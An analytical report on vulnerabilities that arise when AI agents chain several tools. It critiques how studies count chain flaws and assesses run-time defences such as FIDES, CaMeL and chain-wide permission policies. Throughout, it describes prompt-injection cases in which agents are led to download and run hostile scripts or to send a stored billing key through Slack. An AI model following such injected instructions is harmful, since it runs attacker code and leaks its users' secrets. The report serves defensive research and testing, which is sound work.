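A CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product so that users know which version to install. This suits the Git server, whose three records cover the tool that creates repositories, the missing path check and the flaw that overwrites files. GitLab lists the missing path check under one package and one type of weakness, and tells users to install version 2025.12.18 or later.

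The chain has no record of its own. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as an attack scenario that links the flaws in the Git server with the filesystem server. GitLab rates the severity of the path flaw at 8.1 out of 10, and The Hacker News rates it at 7.1, both on version 3 of the scale. Neither score measures how much worse the flaw becomes when the filesystem server is also installed.

The calendar chain has no CVE identifier, according to BeyondMachines. LayerX assigned its own severity score, the maximum of 10. The missing identifier matters because many companies find vulnerable software by comparing what they have installed with lists of CVE records. Such a scan would flag an old Git server but not a computer with both the calendar connector and the command tool.

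Lists organised by event can include cases that have no faulty product. The AI Incident Database includes the report on GitHub's MCP server, and the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for the calendar chain, *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026). These entries record the whole chain, but they can't list a fixed version if no vendor has released one.

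### Why disclosures do not measure prevalence

As far as the published reports show, a count of CVE records would miss three of the four chains and count the Git server three times. Flaws unrelated to chains can also inflate the count, and one feature of Git produced many entries this way. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports on eight flaws that Manifold Security found in seven coding agents. In each, the agent's own code starts Git, which then runs a command from the repository's configuration. On the same day OpenAI published three CVE records for this type of flaw in its Codex agent, crediting three unrelated research groups.

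Which flaws are disclosed also depends heavily on who is looking and what they are looking for. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes five organisations that fixed server-side request forgery in their MCP servers. One independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported all five cases. He had argued in May that unrelated teams would keep making the same mistake, and then found examples. If he had studied chains instead, the public record might now contain more chains and fewer single-tool flaws, even though the software would be the same.

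The companies behind the first three cases in the table all sell security products for AI agents or browsers, so they have a reason to publish striking attacks on well-known software. Chains in obscure servers attract less attention even if they are more common. The vendor's response also matters. Cyata found its chain while trying to show that the problem was serious, and if it had stopped after its first report, there might have been no CVE record or chain to describe.

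The figures in disclosures usually measure exposure. The 10,000 users in the LayerX report had extensions installed, but that doesn't mean anyone attacked them or that they all had the particular pair of tools. Only the figure for the screenshot leak measures actual harm, and it includes only the images Glow found.

The disclosures prove that dangerous chains exist in widely used products, and that people can find them both by reading code and with automated tools. But they can't be used to estimate how common such chains are. For that, researchers would need to draw a sample from a defined population, test every member in the same way and report the ones where they found nothing. None of the researchers did this, and they didn't report how many other combinations they tried or how many proved safe.

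## How much single-call testing misses

Published figures for the share of vulnerabilities that involve a chain range from 3.6 to 82.7 per cent. The studies differ in what they count as one finding and in how much proof they require:

| Study | What counts as one finding | Chain findings | Share | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A "unique" vulnerability in one of 20 agent applications | 302 of 365 | 82.7% | A run of the agent satisfied an oracle |
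| Zha and colleagues, full collection | A report on one of 10,121 MCP servers | 8,422 of 27,123 | 31.1% | A model predicted a harmful effect |
| Zha and colleagues, sample | A confirmed report on one of 100 servers | 19 of 124 | 15.3% | An analyst produced the predicted effect |
| Gandhi and colleagues | A weakness in a collection of 1,587 public skills | 2 of 55 | 3.6% | Three analysts agreed, and the researchers built an attack |

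Each percentage compares one system's chain findings with all of its findings, so none directly measures what single-call testing misses. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same software one tool at a time and in chains, then check which flaws only the chain tests found.

### Counting paths or faults

The percentage of vulnerabilities that need a chain of tools can depend heavily on how they are counted. Suppose a server has one tool that runs any saved file and three that can each save an attacker's text: a file writer, a downloader and a note-taking tool. It also has an image converter with its own command injection flaw. Counting every path to harm gives three chains and one single-tool flaw, so chains make up 75 per cent of the total. Counting the tools where the harm occurs gives two, only one of which needs a chain, so the share is 50 per cent. If the developer adds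 another tool that can save text, the share by path rises to 80 per cent and the share by final tool stays at 50 per cent.

Zha and colleagues originally counted each ordered chain as a separate report. To check how much this affected their results, they grouped reports that had the same final tool and the same kind of flaw. This reduced the number of chain reports by 1,574 (18.7 per cent) and single-tool reports by only 38 (0.2 per cent). Chains' share of all reports fell from 31.1 to 26.8 per cent, so repeated paths inflate the share, but not by much. The grouping relied on the labels in the reports, so the number of separate faults is still unknown.

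Counts of risky pairs depend even more on what qualifies as a risk. Wang and colleagues, who counted plausible risks, estimated that 18.2 per cent of their pattern matches were real. If the same rate holds for pairs of skills, about 8,600 of their 211,575 pairs are risky. The same detector flagged 869 individual skills, so pairs would make up about 91 per cent of the combined total. Gandhi and colleagues, who required a working attack, found only two composite vulnerabilities in a different collection with about 1.26 million pairs.

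Doubling the number of skills in a collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the share of risky combinations tends to rise even if the skills are no more dangerous.

### ChainFuzzer's 83 per cent

Wu and colleagues conclude from their count that single-tool testing would miss most of the security problems in deployed agents. However, they did not run a single-call fuzzer on the 20 applications. The closest they came was an ablation, in which they removed one part of ChainFuzzer at a time and counted the vulnerabilities it still found:

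| Version | Vulnerabilities | Types of sink covered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 365 | 5 |
| Without the search for chains | 63 | 3 |
| Without prompt repair | 96 | 4 |
| Without rewriting test inputs | 132 | 5 |

Removing the search for chains caused the largest drop, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that most of their findings need several tools. But the fuzzer still found 63 vulnerabilities, exactly the number they classify as single-tool. A fuzzer that cannot look for chains will not find any, so the ablation repeats the classification without testing it. Spending the saved time on a thorough search of each sink tool would have been more informative.

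Such a search might have found more than 63. Every sink tool has an input that can influence its dangerous operation, so direct calls should expose at least some flaws of every type. Yet the version of ChainFuzzer without chains found no flaws for two of the five types. AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that Liu and colleagues built to reach one sink with one prompt, found command, code, SQL and template injection in similar applications. The reduced ChainFuzzer must have missed at least one of these four types.

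AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer tested 13 of the same applications, which contained 31 of the 34 vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz found. But ChainFuzzer tested later versions, and Wu and colleagues report only totals for all 20 applications, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show which flaws testing with a single prompt would have missed.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 83 unflagged sinks by hand, which gives a rough estimate of what single prompts miss. They judged that a user's prompt could not get hostile data to 78 of the sinks, and that strict checks made another four safe. The last was the flaw in Devika, which needed a second interaction with the agent. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about 22 per cent of the total. Because this estimate depends on a single case, the true share could be from about 3 to about 60 per cent. The estimate also leaves out attacks through web pages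 and other outside content, which the study did not cover.

Wu and colleagues also do not define "unique". They report 365 unique vulnerabilities but only 199 sink tools, so some tools must account for more than one. A tool can contain several separate flaws, but the total may also include different chains that end in the same flaw. ChainFuzzer tries some chains through both the user's prompt and outside content, and it is unclear whether success by both routes counts once or twice. If the 63 single-tool vulnerabilities are all in different tools, at most 136 of the 199 sink tools (68 per cent) could be dangerous only as part of a chain.

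Chains also had more chances to add to the total, since there were about 12 candidate chains for each sink tool. The 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities come to about 13 per 100 chains, and the 63 single-tool vulnerabilities to about 32 per 100 sink tools. If ChainFuzzer also tested each sink tool once by itself, testing one tool was more likely to find a vulnerability than testing one chain.

The most important question is whether the chains were necessary, and Wu and colleagues report no sink-only control (a run that calls only the last tool) to test this. The missing control matters most for the 225 vulnerabilities where the attack comes through the user's prompt, because the attacker there is the user. That user can ask the agent to call the last tool directly, so the earlier calls are needed only if something prevents a direct call, such as the last tool accepting only the path of a saved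 file.

The other 140 vulnerabilities came through outside content. Even if all of those are multi-tool, at least 162 of the 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities came through the user's prompt. If control runs showed that none of those 162 needed the earlier calls, the multi-tool share would fall from 83 to 38 per cent. It would fall further if some of the chains that begin with outside content also did not need their earlier calls.

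The loose oracle for command injection has less effect on the multi-tool share. Some of the 121 command injections may be harmless, which makes the total of 365 less certain. But even if all 121 were false alarms, at least 181 of the remaining 244 vulnerabilities (74 per cent) would still count as multi-tool.

Outsiders can do little to check that total, because the paper gives neither CVE identifiers nor a working link to its materials. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, describes a serious error that went unnoticed because of a similar gap. The paper on SoFi, a fuzzer for the JavaScript engines in web browsers, claimed seven vulnerabilities in modern engines that turned out not to be bugs. The review assumes that the submitted paper concealed the bug report numbers, as is common practice, so the peer reviewers could not look them up. SoFi did find confirmed vulnerabilities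 in other programs. This case does not show that ChainFuzzer's results are wrong, but it is a reason to want the individual reports before relying on the total.

### What happened when analysts called only the last tool

Zha and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a chain can be necessary to cause harm. As a control, they ran only the last tool in each of their 19 confirmed chains, and it never produced the harmful effect.

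This result is convincing for the inputs they tried, but they don't report how many they tried. The sample is also small. Even if the controls were perfect, finding no unnecessary chains among 19 would be consistent with up to about 15 per cent of such chains being unnecessary.

The researchers also compared SCAN-MCP with other scanners on the same 100 servers:

| Scanner | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed |
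|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which applies fixed rules to code | 27 of 141 | None reported |
| A.I.G, a model-based scanner from Tencent | 70 of 191 | None reported |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 0 of 2 | None reported |
| A model alone, reading the whole project | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 |
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 |

Semgrep, A.I.G and mcp-scanner reported no chains in this test, which is unsurprising because they examined each tool separately. In the mode the researchers used, mcp-scanner only checked whether each tool's code matched its description, not whether the tool was vulnerable. The comparison also doesn't show whether any scanner had flagged the last tool in one of the 19 chains for another reason. A developer would want to know this, because a warning that a command tool relies on a weak blocklist could lead to the same fix, even if the scanner hadn't linked that tool to the file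 writer.

Someone who uses only Semgrep misses more single-tool flaws than chains. SCAN-MCP found 83 confirmed single-tool flaws that Semgrep missed, along with the 19 chains. SCAN-MCP itself missed 43 single-tool flaws that A.I.G found. With SCAN-MCP's filters turned off, the researchers confirmed eight more chains and 36 more single-tool flaws. Chains make up between 10 and 15 per cent of all confirmed findings from every scanner and the unfiltered version of SCAN-MCP. The exact figure depends on how much the scanners' findings overlap, which the paper reports only in part.

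### Why the sample and the full collection differ

Chains made up 15.3 per cent of confirmed findings in the sample but 31.1 per cent of reports in the full collection. Analysts confirmed 95 per cent of the chain reports in the sample and 81 per cent of the single-tool reports, so the gap is not because chain reports were harder to confirm.

The sample contained relatively few chains. Its 100 servers produced 150 reports, 20 of them chains. At the average rate for the full collection, they would have produced about 268 reports, 83 of them chains. This may be partly because none of the 20 came from servers with at least 50 tools, which account for almost a third of the chain reports in the full collection. The sampled chains were also shorter, with more than half having only two tools, compared with 40.5 per cent in the full collection.

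The 15.3 per cent figure is therefore better evidence about small servers than about large ones. The 31.1 per cent figure includes the large servers but depends on unconfirmed predictions.

The agent applications that ChainFuzzer tested had about 50 tools each, compared with about nine on an average MCP server, so chains may really make up a larger share of their flaws. The types of flaw do not explain the gap between the two studies, because comparing only similar flaws widens it. In the reports of Zha and colleagues, chains make up 46 per cent of access control problems, such as a tool that can read too many files, 26 per cent of injection flaws and 8 per cent of server-side request forgery. ChainFuzzer looks only for the last two types, and their combined chain share in those reports is 21 per cent.

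Counting affected servers instead of chains avoids the problem of repeated paths. The 19 confirmed chains were in nine of the 100 servers. The researchers chose the servers at random within groups defined by source and programming language, so 9 per cent is a rough estimate of the share of such servers in the collection. With the usual margin of error for a sample of 100, the range is about 5 to 16 per cent.

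The true proportion could be higher, because nobody knows how many chains SCAN-MCP missed, and it did not look for chains involving more than one server. The figure also describes servers that the researchers collected between April and July 2025, and developers have had more than a year since then to change them and publish new ones.

### Why the figure for skills is so low

Gandhi and colleagues found two composite vulnerabilities and 53 weaknesses in individual skills, so composite vulnerabilities made up 3.6 per cent of the total. Their scanner can also report skills that use undeclared abilities, which is not a vulnerability in itself, but it reported none in this collection, so all 53 are security weaknesses. Some of them involve the same dangerous operation. Grouping these leaves 41 distinct vulnerabilities and raises the composite share to 4.7 per cent.

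The researchers counted a weakness as composite only if it involved more than one skill. A single skill can tell an agent to make many calls, so the other 96 per cent can include weaknesses that involve several tool calls. One such single-skill weakness is in a skill that tells the agent to treat the details of a GitHub issue as the specification for a new feature, and to work without pausing for approval. The agent has to read the issue and then change the code, so an attack would pass through several tools. Another is in a skill that inserts a folder path returned by a local program into a shell command without checking it.

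Of the 41 distinct vulnerabilities, 21 let an attacker's content control the code or commands the agent runs, and five let it leave instructions that the agent follows in later sessions. Many of these probably involve more than one call, so testing each tool separately could miss far more than two of the vulnerabilities in this collection. Some would not meet the strict definition of a multi-tool vulnerability, however, because the last tool is dangerous by itself.

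Checking skills separately missed both composite vulnerabilities, since none of the four skills involved appeared among the scanner's 59 reports on individual skills. In one attack, though, the diagnostic skill appears to send its access token to any address it receives, so a better check of that skill alone might have found the flaw. In the other, the researchers tried to get the agent to take a billing key from its stored history and send it through Slack. That leak needs both skills, because the history supplies the key.

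The percentage is also unstable because it is based on only two cases, and a third would have raised it to 5.4 per cent. It gives every weakness equal weight, although the analysts rated 41 of the 53 single-skill findings as low severity, 11 as medium and one as high. A share of findings can therefore differ greatly from a share of the total risk.

### Missing some flaws or missing most of them

The evidence suggests that single-call tests miss a real class of vulnerability. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 chains that worked when run as sequences, but whose last tools did no harm when called alone under the same conditions. Even if further testing showed that the earlier calls were unnecessary in several of these chains, single-call tests would still miss the cases in which the harm depends on an earlier call.

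The claim that single-call tests miss most vulnerabilities depends on how researchers count. ChainFuzzer's results support the claim only if the 302 multi-tool findings are separate flaws and most of them needed a chain, and Wu and colleagues demonstrate neither. In the other two studies, single-tool or single-skill findings outnumber chains by more than five to one among confirmed cases. But those studies leave out chains that cross servers or stay within one skill, so they do not show that chains are rare.

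Earlier calls can also make an attack more likely to succeed without being necessary for it. In simulated tests for *STAC*, Li and colleagues found that the final harmful request succeeded in 72.8 per cent of cases when sent alone and in 95.1 per cent after earlier steps. A study that labels each vulnerability as either single-tool or multi-tool misses this difference.

For a fair comparison, researchers would run a single-call fuzzer and a chain fuzzer on the same versions of the same applications for the same amount of time. They would count flaws by the code that needs to change and run a sink-only control for every chain. The 13 applications that AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer have in common would be a good place to start.

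None of the three studies reports its share for more than one model, so the effect of newer models is unclear. ChainFuzzer's figure is the most likely to change, because every finding required GPT-5.1 to follow the chain. A newer model might follow more chains or refuse more of the test inputs. The 19 confirmed chains in MCP servers depend less on the choice of model, because analysts made those calls themselves.

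## Where a discovered chain can be broken

In the patch example, a developer with a reproduced chain has three places to look: the entry point, where the download tool brings in the attacker's text; the carrier, which is the saved script; and the sink argument, which is the text that the run tool executes. A scanner that flags only the run tool shows just one place. Wu and colleagues propose three remedies but did not test them.

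### Three remedies for the patch chain

The most direct remedy is to restrict what the sink accepts. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing free-form commands with a fixed template and validated arguments, and limiting network tools to approved hosts. In the patch chain, the run tool could accept only scripts that an administrator has installed. This would break every chain that ends with that tool running a new script, including undiscovered ones. But the agent could no longer run the patch, or any script it had written itself, which is much of what a programming agent is for. A milder restriction, such as accepting only a command to run the project's tests, can leave a gap, because an agent that saves a downloaded script among the test files can still execute it.

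Another remedy is to have tools exchange data only as typed objects that record which tool produced the content, what kind of content it is, and whether it came from the user or from outside. The write tool would return such an object for the saved patch, and the run tool would no longer accept an arbitrary file path. Most of the work would fall to developers, who would have to make every tool that handles the data preserve the record. A server from another company may return only plain text. Files that other programs wrote have no record, so the system has to either reject them or trust them without evidence.

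The remaining remedy is a check just before the sink that blocks the call if its argument derives from untrusted content. This does little to limit database queries, because a developer can pass the untrusted value as a parameter, which the database treats only as data. Scripts have no equivalent, because the user wants the agent to execute them. The check would block genuine patches as well as malicious ones, because both come from the web. The user would then have to inspect and approve the patch, or do without it.

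### Permissions for a whole chain

A system can also set permissions for a combination of tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives every tool a policy covering the sensitivity of the data it handles, whether that data may leave the organisation, the parts of the network where the tool may run, and how long a session may last. Before a session starts, the system combines the policies of all the tools the agent requested and keeps the strictest value of each element, so the chain has only the permissions that all its tools share.

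Suppose an agent requests three tools that handle equally sensitive data and send nothing outside the company. With invented details, their policies could look like this:

| Tool | Where it may run | Longest session |
|---|---|---|
| Code search | Office network, test network | 48 hours |
| Code runner | Test network, cloud network | 12 hours |
| Report writer | Office network, cloud network | 24 hours |

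The code search and the code runner can work together on the test network for up to 12 hours. Each of the other two pairs also has one network in common. But no network permits all three tools, so the system rejects the full set. A reviewer who checked only pairs would have missed this conflict.

Schneider and colleagues tried the method on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In the default mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the chain. In the looser mode, a tool without clearance may handle sensitive data as long as no tool in the chain can send it outside.

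| Combinations of policies | Blocked in default mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| 560 triples | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These figures count combinations of policies, so they don't measure how many attacks the system stops or how many useful tasks it prevents. They also depend on how the researchers classified the tools. The system could prevent many useful tasks, because the email policy is incompatible with every other policy in the collection. An agent with the email tool could not even read the company wiki.

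The rules mainly prevent leaks. They would reject the patch chain, but only because a tool that contacts the web could send out confidential data. Even in the default mode, they allow the file writer and the sandboxed code runner to be used together, although an attacker could use that pair to save a script and run it.

The check before the session also ignores the order of calls. A second check runs during the session and tracks the data the agent has actually read. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads salary records and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and the system blocks the upload and ends the session. But under the published rules, this session should never have started, because the database tool is rated confidential and the upload tool sends data outside. The same rules should also have stopped the paper's example of a harmless session, in which an agent reads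 public documents with a tool rated confidential and posts a summary to Slack.

Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a company can correct a policy that blocks legitimate work but cannot undo a leak. They also want a central security team to set minimum requirements, because a tool's developers have an incentive to write the most permissive policy that lets the tool run smoothly.

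### Testing fixes against working attacks

Gandhi and colleagues tested fixes for the 55 weaknesses they had confirmed in public skills. Their scanner's mitigation module proposed a fix for each:

| Fix | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Edit the skill's instructions and change the agent's permissions | 20 |
| Edit the instructions only | 17 |
| Replace the skill | 13 |
| Edit the skill's code | 4 |
| Replace the skill and change the agent's permissions | 1 |

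The researchers replayed each attack three times, withholding any approval that the harmful step required. They then checked whether the agent could still do the legitimate task when given the approvals it needed. For 47 weaknesses, the fix blocked all three replays and the agent could still do the task. Six fixes gave partial protection. The researchers couldn't test the other two because the sandbox's network restrictions prevented them from installing the replacement skills.

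Three failed attacks are weak evidence by themselves that a fix works. In the earlier tests, GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction hidden in the session history in two of 12 runs. At that rate, three attacks in a row would fail about 58 per cent of the time even without a fix. Gandhi and colleagues reduced this problem by also requiring evidence that the fix had taken effect. They classed a fix as partial if it only instructed the agent to ask for confirmation, because hostile text could cause the agent to ignore that instruction.

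The trials provide little evidence about chains, since only two of the 55 weaknesses were composite and the paper doesn't report their outcomes separately. But the attack from the session history through Slack shows how a developer can choose where to break a chain. The module didn't change the skill that retrieves old sessions, and instead searched for another way to send messages.

It considered eight replacements. One didn't work with the user's agent, three sent messages without any check, one offered an optional review, and two relied on instructions to the agent. The eighth used an MCP tool with its own permission setting. The original skill sent messages through the shell, so a user who had approved shell commands in advance had also approved Slack messages. With the MCP tool, the user can keep shell commands approved and still confirm every message, which adds a step each time.

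### Whether run-time rules replace the search

A system that tracks the origin of all data and checks every tool call could stop chains that no fuzzer has found. If it worked perfectly, developers would have much less reason to search for individual chains.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is one such system. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter labels. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. FIDES then applies two main rules:

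- A call with serious consequences may proceed only if the decision to make it and its arguments are all trusted.
- A tool may send data only to people who have permission to read it.

A simple agent with these rules would be almost useless after reading one web page, because everything the model wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents, or use a separate model with no tools to extract something from it.

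Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark with simulated email and banking tools. With the rules on, they found no successful attacks after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The older GPT-4o completed the following shares of tasks when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
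| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In CaMeL, another system of this kind, one model writes a program for the task before any untrusted data arrives, and a second model reads the data but cannot call tools. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on the banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the program for the user's task would never contain the calls the attacker needed, so fixing the plan in advance was usually enough to block the attack. When CaMeL's data-flow rules were also on, every attack failed in the runs that finished, but the agent completed only 37.5 per cent of its tasks, compared with 66.7 or 70.8 per cent without the rules, depending on the model.

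The agent that Garby and colleagues built lost much less. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75 per cent of the tasks with its rules always on, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It loses less partly because it lets the model declare, before reading any outside data, that certain untrusted values are acceptable for the task. Both successful attacks used this exception. The user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Removing the exception would block these attacks, but also the payment the user wanted. A request to find and run a patch creates the same conflict, because the user has asked the agent to act on content whose author is unknown.

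The rules also have to cover the right chains. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks each action against the history of everything that may have influenced it. The paper's main example is a rule that blocks a message to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. That rule would not stop the patch chain, which sends no message. FORGE could enforce another rule against running downloaded code, but somebody would first have to realise the agent needed it. The paper states that FORGE's guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

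Small differences in a rule's wording matter too. Costa and colleagues also discuss a weaker rule that requires only the decision to call a tool to be trusted. Under that rule, an agent could download a patch into a variable, save it and run it without the planning model reading it. A hostile script would still run, because each decision would follow from the user's request. A chain fuzzer could reveal that this rule was too weak for the run tool.

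FIDES normally treats the user's messages as trusted, which suits an agent working for its owner. But most of the vulnerabilities Wu and colleagues reported came through a malicious user's prompt. The usual labels also would not prevent the loss of the patent application in *STAC*, because the attacker makes every request as the user. An operator could label users as untrusted, but the stricter rule would then block any consequential action they requested.

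Tracking origins through a language model is also difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may paraphrase hostile text, or use it to choose the next tool without copying any of it. As a precaution, FIDES gives the model's output the labels of everything the model has read. This doesn't prevent indirect leaks, in which an observer learns something from the order of the agent's calls. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stronger guarantee would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

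Labels also have to last as long as the data. If an agent saves a script from the web on Monday and runs it on Friday, the script must still be labeled as web content when it is checked on Friday. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by keeping labels on stored results from one request to the next.

Finally, the enforcement software can have bugs. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL lost track of where a value had come from, so its rules no longer applied. They give a computer-checked proof that their own system cannot make this kind of error, though the proof doesn't establish that a developer has labelled the sources correctly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one run-time defence against attacks that adapt to it, and leaves the same test of CaMeL to future work.

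Run-time rules can reduce the harm from undiscovered chains, but developers who use them still need to test the rules against known chains and look for carriers that lose their labels.

### New tools and new models

Adding one tool to an agent with 50 creates 100 new ordered pairs and 477,851 new sequences of up to four different tools. A tester can start with these chains, which all include the new tool. But a new tool's description can change how the model uses the existing tools, as the attacks with hostile tools showed, so chains that the agent previously ignored may become likely.

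Adding a tool calls for new tests because it can make existing tools dangerous in new ways. For example, a new file writer can give an existing command tool something harmful to run. Updating a tool can have the same effect, so it also calls for new tests. Schneider and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs to assess only the new tool, because under their method it can never loosen the policy for a chain. This is true of the permissions the policy records, but it doesn't cover what the new tool makes possible.

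Replacing the model leaves the tools unchanged but may change how they are used. In the CaMeL tests without data-flow rules, two attacks succeeded because the model had written a program that let a file's contents determine which tools to call. This broke the separation between planning and reading untrusted data. Another model might have written a safer program for the same task.

Tests that call the tools directly don't depend on the model, so a developer needs to repeat them only when the tools, their settings or their shared state change. Tests that run the whole agent also need repeating when the model changes, including tests of attacks that an earlier fix blocked.
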